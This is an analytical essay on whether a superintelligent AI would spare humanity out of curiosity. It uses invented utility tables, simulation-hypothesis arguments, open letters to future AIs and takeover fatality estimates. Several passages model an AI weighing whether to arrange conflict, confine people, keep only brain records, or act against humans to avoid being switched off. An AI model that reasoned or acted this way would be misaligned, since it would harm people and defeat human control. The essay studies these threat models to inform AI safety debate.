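How much would an AI have to care about people before it stopped arranging conflict? Suppose it can choose to give people calm lives, leave them free to run their own affairs, or arrange conflict among them. The scores below are invented and only illustrate how the choice works.

| | Interest to the AI | Welfare of the people |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 6 | 9 |
| Freedom | 8 | 6 |
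| Arranged conflict | 10 | 2 |

The AI chooses whichever option has the highest total:

total = interest + w × welfare

The weight w is the amount of interest the AI would give up to raise people's welfare by one point. An AI that is only curious has a weight of zero.

| Weight on welfare (w) | Calm | Freedom | Arranged conflict | The AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | conflict |
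| 0.4 | 9.6 | 10.4 | 10.8 | conflict |
| 0.6 | 11.4 | 11.6 | 11.2 | freedom |
| 1 | 15.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 | calm |

An AI that gives people's welfare a weight (w) of 0.4 cares a little about them but still arranges conflict. When w passes 0.5, it chooses freedom over conflict, because freedom is two points less interesting but gives people four more points of welfare. When w passes about 0.67, it chooses calm over freedom, taking away people's freedom to protect them from trouble.

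The range of weights in which people stay free is narrow partly because free people score 6 for welfare. That score is based on the assumption that they make mistakes and sometimes hurt each other. But people may also live better lives because they are in charge of them. If freedom scored 8 for welfare, it would beat conflict at any weight above a third, and calm would win only above a weight of 2. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the AI thinks being free is part of a good life.

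Alexander's control group changes the choice again. Suppose the AI can split humanity into two equal groups, give each a different option, and gain three extra points of interest from comparing them. At any weight below about 0.57, it would leave one half free and arrange conflict for the other. Between about 0.57 and 2.7, it would give one half freedom and the other calm, and above that it would choose calm for everyone. An AI with a weight of 0.55 would therefore make four billion people miserable, although it would have left everyone free without the extra points for comparison.

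A calm world might not last either. A reader of *Living with AGI*, a proposal for how humanity could avoid extinction, argued that if people no longer thought or grew for themselves, simulations of happy agents might do just as well or better. Even an AI that put a very high weight on welfare might come to see a changeless human paradise as redundant and phase it out, unless it cared about the welfare of these people in particular.

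### Can an author be surprised?

One possible reply to the worry about manufactured drama is that an AI that wrote every twist itself would learn nothing from watching, since an author usually knows how the story will end. This fits danieltjw's "Interesting World hypothesis" in the long online essay *AI Futures*. The hypothesis predicts that independent AIs would be curious and would give people more autonomy, because free people would make the world more stimulating for the AIs.

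danieltjw argues that autonomy is a better aim than happiness or well-being. An AI that maximised happiness might turn people into addicts, and one that maximised well-being might become a heavy-handed guardian. An AI that wanted to widen people's options would let them take risks, and even leave. It would also dislike surveillance states, where people with unusual ideas learn to keep quiet, and the essay suggests that Alan Turing might have gone on working in peace under such an AI. In the toy choice, this amounts to saying that freedom deserves more than 8 points for interest and arranged conflict deserves fewer than 10.

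Severe hardship can make people more alike and easier to predict, so an AI that wanted surprises would have some reason to keep people fed, healthy and educated. Suppose a person is equally likely to spend tomorrow in any of 64 ways. An observer needs six bits to record which one it was (2⁶ = 64). If she is starving, she may have only four realistic options, all of them ways to get food, and the observer needs just two bits.

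An AI can set harsh conditions without scripting how people respond. The producers of a survival show choose the island and ration the rice, but they don't know who will win. Scientists also set up experiments without knowing how they will end. In the film *The Truman Show*, a man grows up on a television set built as a town, surrounded by actors. The producers stage his father's drowning to make him afraid of the water, so that he won't try to leave. Nobody has written his lines, and the audience watches him because his reactions, including his grief and fear, are genuine.

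It also matters whether the AI wants surprise or drama. A free afternoon has more possible outcomes than a duel, which may have only two, but more people would stop to watch the duel. The hypothesis that AI would keep humans for their variety fits an AI that likes to see many different things happen. But an AI that likes high stakes has a reason to put people in danger, and their freedom to choose how they respond may make the danger more entertaining.

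Freedom doesn't guarantee people's welfare, even if an AI never interferes. Free people have always fought wars and neglected their neighbours, and an AI that wanted to see what they would do next might decide that helping would spoil the result. Wildlife film crews usually leave animals alone for a similar reason, even when a chick is about to freeze, because they want to film natural behaviour. A BBC crew filming *Dynasties* made an exception and dug a ramp in the snow for penguins trapped in a gully. The crew's interest in penguins gave them a reason to keep filming, but it took sympathy to make them help.

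danieltjw seems to recognise that such sympathy might be unusual. The essay compares a friendly AI to an activist who wants to save an endangered species, and it adds that other AIs might consider this one "weird or defective" for taking an active interest in humans. It also suggests that most independent AIs might not want to communicate with us at all. Both remarks are hard to square with the claim that any curious AI would want free people around.

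### Simulations that end when they get boring

Some people think humanity may already be somebody's entertainment. Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, considers the possibility that our descendants will make detailed simulations of the past whose inhabitants don't know they are simulated. If there were enough of these simulations, a person living through what looks like our time might well be in one. The Prindle Institute (2023), an ethics centre, suggests that an advanced civilisation might run them to learn something, such as how a coronavirus spreads on planets like Earth, or just for enjoyment.

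Hanson, an economist, suspects that the vast majority of simulations would be for entertainment. He describes a simulated party at the turn of the millennium, put on for one guest from the future. If the guest wanders off into the city, the program may erase the other partygoers and fill the streets with new people. If he gets bored, the simulation may end. A partygoer who knew this and wanted to live would try to keep him entertained.

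Nobody can know that they are in this particular simulation, but Hanson thinks even a small chance of being in some simulation should slightly affect how people live. He assumes they want the usual things, such as a long life and a good reputation. All else equal, he argues, they should live more for today, try to take part in pivotal events and keep any famous people around them interested. They should also be entertaining, which could mean being funny, heroic, pathetic or violent, "in a word 'dramatic'". Even martyrdom might be worthwhile if the story was good enough that other people would want to simulate it again.

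Hanson's advice to care less about others rests on the possibility that a simulation would save computing power by using crude programs for faraway people, like film extras who mumble nonsense in a crowd scene. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she is in a simulation, and that half the faraway people in it would be fakes. She should then expect a donation abroad to help 10 per cent fewer people than it appears to. That would hardly justify ignoring the poor, and Hanson says only that she should care somewhat less. *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* argues that the same possibility gives people one more reason to doubt that shaping the far future is vastly more valuable than improving lives in the nearer term.

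Musk has a more cheerful version. *We're Probably Living in a Simulation, Elon Musk Says* reports that he once asked the podcaster Joe Rogan why anyone would make a boring simulation. In the 2026 interview with Patel, he said that whoever runs the simulations would end the boring ones, as people do with their own. The interesting ones would survive by a kind of natural selection, so "the most interesting outcome is the most likely". He joked that humanity has to stay interesting enough for somebody to keep paying its "cosmic AWS bill", a reference to Amazon's cloud computing service.

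Musk's conclusion doesn't follow, even if his premise is true. Suppose there are 1,000 simulations, of which 900 are boring, 95 are fairly interesting and 5 are extraordinary. If the operators end all the boring ones, someone in a surviving simulation is still 19 times as likely to be in a fairly interesting one as in an extraordinary one. His conclusion would need a further assumption, for instance that the operators make many copies of their favourites. As evidence, he said that events often seem ironic, pointing out that OpenAI is closed and Stability AI is unstable, but it is easy to remember the names that fit.

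Musk's theory is also much less reassuring than he makes it sound. If it were true, human history would show how poorly an audience protects the people it watches. Whoever was watching would have kept the simulation running through the Black Death, the slave trade and two world wars. They may not have caused any of these, but they didn't stop them, and they may have found them more interesting than the years of peace.

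### Living for an audience

If people owed their survival to being entertaining to watch, improvements in their lives could endanger them. A long peace would be dangerous because it might bore the audience, so a diplomat who prevented a war could be putting everyone at risk. The same would be true of a cure for a common disease if it made life duller.

People also wouldn't know how to please the audience. Hanson admits that our descendants' tastes will probably differ from ours, so he recommends the features that good stories share across cultures. This might work for human descendants, but it would help much less with a superintelligence, which could care mainly about fingerprints. People might start fights to hold its attention and suffer without making it any more interested.

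Some people would also be less safe than others. An AI could keep humanity running for the sake of a few thousand remarkable lives and save effort on all the others, as Hanson's party program does with the people outside the building. Most people lead fairly quiet lives, which they value for reasons that wouldn't interest a stranger. A mother wants her son to live whether or not he is fascinating, but an AI that kept people for entertainment wouldn't care about them in that way.

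If the AI's entertainment consisted of simulated people, their suffering would matter morally only if they could feel it. In *Nick Bostrom*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Bostrom argues that a technologically mature civilisation could create simulations with conscious beings inside them. Many philosophers agree that this is possible in principle, because they think a mind depends on how its parts work together, whatever they are made of. Others believe that consciousness needs a living body, so even a perfect simulation of a person in pain would involve no pain. Banks, who thought machine consciousness very likely, mocked the claim that matter can't become self-aware by leaving his readers, who are themselves self-aware matter, to spot the problem. That is a good answer to anyone who says no physical thing can be conscious, but it doesn't prove that a computer can be.

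A simulation's level of detail probably matters too. Alexander mentions the citizens of the computer game SimCity, who consist of little more than preferences about traffic, and it would be odd to worry about their feelings. A simulation that reproduced everything a human brain does would be far more serious. An AI that wanted to know how people behave in a war might need simulations that detailed, so the most informative drama could also be the most likely to hurt someone.

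Nobody knows at what point simulated people would become conscious, but the number of victims could be enormous. Suppose an AI ran a thousand simulated world wars with eight billion people in each, and there was only a 1 per cent chance that the people were conscious. The expected number of conscious victims would be 80 billion, ten times the number of people now alive. It is reasonable to object to basing so much on a guess of 1 per cent, but it would be reckless to treat the chance as zero.

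Hanson tells readers who may be simulated how to live longer and avoid pain, which makes sense only if a simulated life can go well or badly for the person living it. A merely curious AI would not have to care how that life goes. Alexander says he doesn't know whether the humans in the AI's simulations would be conscious, "and the AI wouldn't care".

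## Letters to a future AI and the price of sparing humans

Hanson advised people who might be living in a simulation to keep their audience entertained. Other writers have appealed directly to a future AI in open letters asking it not to kill us, which they hope it will read during training or soon afterwards. They aimed to persuade even an AI that didn't care about people, so they had good reason to include any argument from novelty or information that might work.

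### What the letters offer

*Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) suggests around 40 arguments for sparing humans. Turchin writes mainly for a "Young AI", one that has begun to improve itself but isn't yet superintelligent, since a superintelligence could think of all the arguments without his help. He puts the chance that such a message would make an unsafe AI safer at about 1 per cent. In a forum discussion of the message, a reader pointed out that it shows how badly Turchin wants the conclusion to be true, which gives an AI a reason to discount his arguments.

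Several of Turchin's arguments are about information. Each person holds a lot of unique information, which he thinks would take few resources to store but be almost impossible to reconstruct. An AI might want to simulate human history to estimate what kinds of alien AI it could meet. Earth may also be one of the most unusual planets in the universe. On entertainment, Turchin quotes a Reddit user who suggested that AIs might keep people as pets, and mentions the artist George Widener, who makes complicated pictures out of digits. Widener hopes that a future AI will enjoy solving them and want to keep people around.

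James Miller, an economist at Smith College, and three co-authors published *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* on 18 March 2023. Most of it concerns things an AI might fear, such as a hidden trap in its own code or being in a simulation designed to test it. Some of it covers what people could offer. An AI might discover a use for humans later, and keeping them could take fewer resources than bringing them back. Most people would happily go on producing training data. They could also serve as ambassadors to aliens, who might be able to tell the original humans from recreated ones. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, Miller cautiously puts humanity's chance of survival at between 10 and 40 per cent. He thinks the best hope is that even an AI with the wrong goals might see some practical benefit in keeping us.

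Chakrabarti (2025) reworked the letter as *Epistle to the Successors* and gave more space to human variety. He suggests that human ways of handling information might complement the AI's own, and that the AI could show Earth to aliens as an "exquisite ornament". He also argues for keeping billions of people, because a few of them produce ideas unlike anything before and the rest sustain the civilisation in which those few can appear. However, he asks the AI only to put off replacing us, perhaps for hundreds of years.

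Another letter, *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, argues that humans might notice the AI's blind spots. It asks the AI to upgrade human minds as far as it thinks safe. If the AI did so, the minds it kept might not stay human for long.

### How critics answer

The critic who compared humans to three-toed sloths went through the 2023 letter's arguments one at a time and concluded that some are good reasons to keep a few thousand people. The AI could house them in a space habitat, where it could shut off the air or release sedatives if they caused trouble.

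The critic answers the offer of training data more generally, by arguing that people can provide nothing an AI couldn't provide for itself faster and with less waste. This is too strong for today's language models, which still benefit from human writing, but it may well be true of a superintelligence. As for ambassadors, the critic expects most aliens to be AIs themselves. If the AI wanted to study dreams or other odd features of biological minds, it could keep a collection of brains. It could also extract anything new to it from Earth's genes and then sterilise the planet.

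Another reader replied to the 2023 letter in the role of an AI that wants only to make squiggles. This AI would keep humans while it was unsure whether they could help it make squiggles. But its top priority would be to find the best strategy, and once it had found one, it would no longer have that reason to keep them. This seems the right answer to any argument that an AI should keep people in case they turn out to be useful.

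Chakrabarti's point about rare people is harder to dismiss, because a reserve of a few thousand people would probably include none of them. But the point holds only if the AI wants their ideas and can't get better ones from minds it has designed.

Another reader worried that the letters could make things worse by persuading an AI to keep people alive but not to give them lives worth living. The 2023 letter asks for conditions at least as good as today's, but the arguments about option value and information would apply equally well to keeping humans as prisoners.

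### Earth's share of the Sun

All three longer letters also argue that sparing humans would cost an AI very little, and sunlight gives one measure of the cost. Earth intercepts a disc of light with the planet's own radius, r. By the time sunlight gets here, it has spread over a sphere whose radius, R, is the distance from the Sun. Earth's share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

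πr² / 4πR² = (r / 2R)² = (6.37 × 10⁶ m / 2.99 × 10¹¹ m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, but left a hole so that light could still reach Earth, would give up one part in 2.2 billion of its energy. Yudkowsky got the $77 he imagined asking Bernard Arnault for by taking the same share of a $170 billion fortune.

Yudkowsky notes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Feeding people takes more sunlight than this, because crops turn only a small part of the light they use into food.

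The answer is different for matter. Turchin estimates that an AI could house each person in a space station with ten tonnes of material, or about 100 billion tonnes for everyone. Earth weighs some 60 billion times as much, and he estimates that it makes up half of the easily available solid matter in the inner solar system. Moving everyone to space stations would therefore use less than one part in 100 billion of that matter, while leaving Earth alone would put half of it out of reach. He adds that Earth's gravity makes it harder to mine than the asteroids, so an AI might not lose much by leaving it alone, though an AI in a hurry to build collectors around the Sun might well want Earth's material too.

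Leaving the Sun intact could be an even bigger sacrifice. *On Eating the Sun* describes it as the most "nutritious" thing nearby, because it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years and a computer's ultimate limits depend on its mass and energy. If an AI took the Sun apart, Earth would lose its present sunlight. Life could survive if the AI lit the planet artificially, but sparing Earth would then take some effort.

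Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that delay is probably the main drawback for an AI of sparing humans. He expects that keeping people physically alive would slow its industrial expansion by less than a month, and almost certainly by less than a year. The AI would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, because it has so much time to use them.

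An impatient AI would judge this differently. If it valued everything 5 per cent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the total value by about 0.4 per cent, or about four million times a billionth.

The critic of the 2023 letter also objects that free people might not stay within their original share of the Sun's energy. If humanity started with all the sunlight that reaches Earth and its energy use grew by 1 per cent a year, it would be using the Sun's entire output in about 2,160 years. The critic acknowledges that population growth tends to slow as people become better off, but doubts that people would accept limits from an AI that could give them abundance. So humanity's share stays small only if its population remains roughly the size it is, either by itself or because the AI keeps it that size.

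### A small cost still needs a reason

An AI may not spare Earth even if doing so would take as small a share of its resources as $77 is of Arnault's $170 billion. Yudkowsky replies to people who expect an AI to spare Earth because the solar system is large that Arnault would give up $77 only "if he wanted to". His wealth would explain almost nothing about why he did it. Even if he gave $77 to one random project after another, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion projects, and there are far more possible projects than that.

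Yudkowsky doesn't think an easygoing AI would solve the problem. If a company built an AI that moved to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and left people alone, the company would consider it a failure and build another. A lazy AI might also find that the easiest way to achieve its goals was to build a more energetic AI.

His opponents often accept this reasoning. In a comment on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the LessWrong version of the same essay, one critic agreed that superintelligences that don't care about us won't spare the sunlight. The disagreement is about whether they would care a little. If sparing Earth means giving up one part in 2.2 billion of what an AI values, a reason worth one part in a million is about 2,200 times as strong as it needs to be, but an AI with no reason to spare Earth wouldn't give up even that little.

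*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a 2025 essay, argues that an advanced AI would probably have a slight reason to spare humans. In this view, humanity probably survives and lives well but never controls more than a tiny part of the universe. Training on human writing, or a partly successful attempt to give an AI good values, might leave it feeling about us as most people would feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't want that civilisation to die out if saving it took few resources and carried no risk.

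The essay also argues that farm animals suffer because they are useful, whereas a mature superintelligence would have no use for people and so no reason to put them through anything unpleasant. This is almost the opposite of the interest argument. An AI that found humans fascinating might be tempted to experiment on them, while one that felt only mild goodwill would have no motive to do more than leave them their share. The essay acknowledges that its argument depends on this goodwill.

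One reader thought this balance was very fragile, because people would die out if they were worth slightly less to the AI than other uses of their resources, and would presumably get some real power if they were worth more. Another pointed out that an AI in a hurry to use Earth's surface might not want to wait until it had found a way to save everyone.

### How many people would die?

Greenblatt guesses that about half of the people alive would die if AIs with goals their developers never intended seized effectively all power. He puts the chance of human extinction in that case at around 25 per cent.

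He starts with an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care a bit or because somebody else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for it. He doesn't list curiosity about humans. After allowing for cases where the motive is too weak, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills everyone at 15 per cent. He adds about 4 per cent for AIs that actively want to kill or drastically alter people, and 5 per cent for the takeover itself. If humanity survives, he still expects about 35 per cent of people to die, many of them during the takeover or in earlier failed attempts.

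He counts scanning someone's brain and keeping only the copy as a death, unless the person would accept it on reflection. So an AI could cause extinction by his definition if it converted everyone into digital records without asking, to keep the information they contain.

Greenblatt says these are rough guesses, and the result depends heavily on the first. A reader who agreed with most of his reasoning put the chance that the AIs would care "even a little bit" at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. If 15 per cent of AIs had the motive and it was enough in 85 per cent of those cases, people would be safe from industrial expansion only about 13 per cent of the time. Using Greenblatt's 85 per cent for the first guess raises that to 72 per cent. The reader also suspected that if training did leave an AI with some attachment to humans, crude simulated people who praised its work all day would probably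 satisfy it.

A later contribution to the debate put expected deaths after a takeover at about 89 per cent. It grouped extinction with a future in which a tiny fraction of humanity survives in "zoo-like conditions", roughly the outcome that the critic of the 2023 letter recommended.

### What free people might do

Sparing humans would take energy, matter and time, and people left free could also interfere with the AI's plans. *But why would the AI kill us?* gives this as a reason for an AI to attack early, since people are "clever antagonists" who might build other AIs. The critic of the 2023 letter thinks that building machines is what humans do best, and that they would never stop looking for a way to regain control. A rival AI could be a match for a superintelligence even if humans themselves are not.

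A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose an AI values the interest it gets from free people at 10 points a year and the resources they use at 1 point. Each year there is a chance p that they do something that loses it 20,000 points. If it confines people instead, they do less that interests it, and its net gain is 5.5 points a year. If it keeps only records of people, its net gain is 2 points a year. Neither captives nor records put it at risk.

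value of freedom = 10 − 1 − 20,000p

Freedom is better than confinement only if 9 − 20,000p is more than 5.5, which means p must be below 0.0175 per cent a year, or about one in 5,700.

| Yearly chance of the loss (p) | Value of freedom | The AI chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | freedom |
| 0.01% | 7 | freedom |
| 0.0175% | 5.5 | either freedom or confinement |
| 0.03% | 3 | confinement |
| 0.05% | −1 | confinement |

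At the threshold, the chance that people would seriously harm the AI within a century is only 1.7 per cent. The AI could therefore lock them up even if it were 98 per cent sure that they would do it no such harm.

In this calculation, being unpredictable can cause people to lose their freedom. Suppose p is 0.01 per cent, so freedom is worth 7 and the AI leaves people free. If they then become more surprising, their yearly interest rises from 10 points to 12, but p also rises to 0.03 per cent. Freedom is now worth 5 (12 − 1 − 6), and the AI confines them. If they had instead become duller, with interest falling to 8 and p to 0.005 per cent, freedom would be worth 6 and they would have stayed free. The AI would also need to know that p was low. That is difficult if people really are impossible to forecast, because one unusual person in eight billion might be enough to cause the loss.

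A secure AI could ignore most of this. If it had spread across many stars, so that the worst thing people on Earth could do would take 2 points from it rather than 20,000, freedom would be worth at least 7 points even if they did it every year. Or it could guard against them. With p close to zero, freedom is worth 3.5 points more than confinement, so the AI could put up to that much into precautions each year. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats such protection as taking few resources for a superintelligence with a strong enough advantage. People barred from building powerful computers would be less free than they are now, but much freer than captives.

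The danger to humans is greatest before the AI is secure. Turchin thinks a Young AI would worry much more about people switching it off than about losing the use of their atoms. But he argues that trying to kill them would be a mistake because it would provoke fierce resistance, and that the AI would do better to make itself indestructible.

The calculation partly supports him. At p = 0.03 per cent, confinement is worth 2.5 points a year more than freedom. But if trying to confine eight billion people carried a 1 per cent chance of the 20,000-point loss, the expected loss would be 200 points, which the AI would need 80 years to recover. If it expected to be secure sooner than that, it would do better to wait and leave people free. This argument holds only while people can still resist. If an AI could confine everyone without risk while rival AIs were still a threat, it would have no reason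 to wait.

### A few thousand people or a few milligrams

Very rich people sometimes pay to preserve things that interest them. In the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a reader gave the example of Jeff Bezos, who recovered Apollo 11 rocket engines from the ocean floor and gave them to the Smithsonian. But the reader warned that people wouldn't get to choose what an AI preserved, which might be a brain scan in storage.

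Turchin's own figures show how tempting the cheaper options are.

| What the AI keeps | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Earth and everyone on it | Half the easily available solid matter in the inner solar system |
| Everyone, in space stations | About 100 billion tonnes |
| A small group on one space base | Several thousand tonnes or less |
| Records | Several milligrams |

Keeping a small group of humans would take tens of millions of times less material than keeping everyone, and the group would find it much harder to build a rival AI. Its members could still surprise the AI a little, invent things and have children. An AI that wanted living examples of humanity, but didn't much care about Chakrabarti's rare thinkers, would have little reason to keep more people.

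Turchin says the few milligrams would hold exabytes of data. One exabyte divided among eight billion people is 125 megabytes each, which might be enough for a lifetime of letters and the ways a person's genome differs from a standard one, but not for a detailed brain scan. Scanning everyone would take more storage, though still a trivial amount for an AI that controlled a solar system. Greenblatt thinks keeping everyone alive as digital minds might take around a trillionth of its resources.

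Records also weaken the argument that an AI should keep people alive in case it needs them later. Turchin himself asks an AI that has decided to kill us to do it reversibly, by freezing or at least scanning our brains. The discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a more extreme case, in which an AI keeps only genetic data and internet archives. After everyone alive today was dead, it could grow new people and raise them in a society of AIs pretending to be human.

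Aliens might even want the records. On the website for If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that sends out probes to harvest the stars and eventually meets aliens who have their own superintelligence. The aliens might buy a copy of the record of Earth and run digital humans for their own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the most plausible story they know in which humanity lives on after such an AI takes over, but they don't consider it a happy one.

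The AI could sell the same record to every civilisation it met without needing a living human. Living people would have an advantage only if the buyers insisted on originals, a hope expressed in the 2023 letter. Greenblatt's more pessimistic reader doubts that many aliens would. They would have to feel a sadness at the loss of humans in particular that a trillion other happy beings couldn't make up for.
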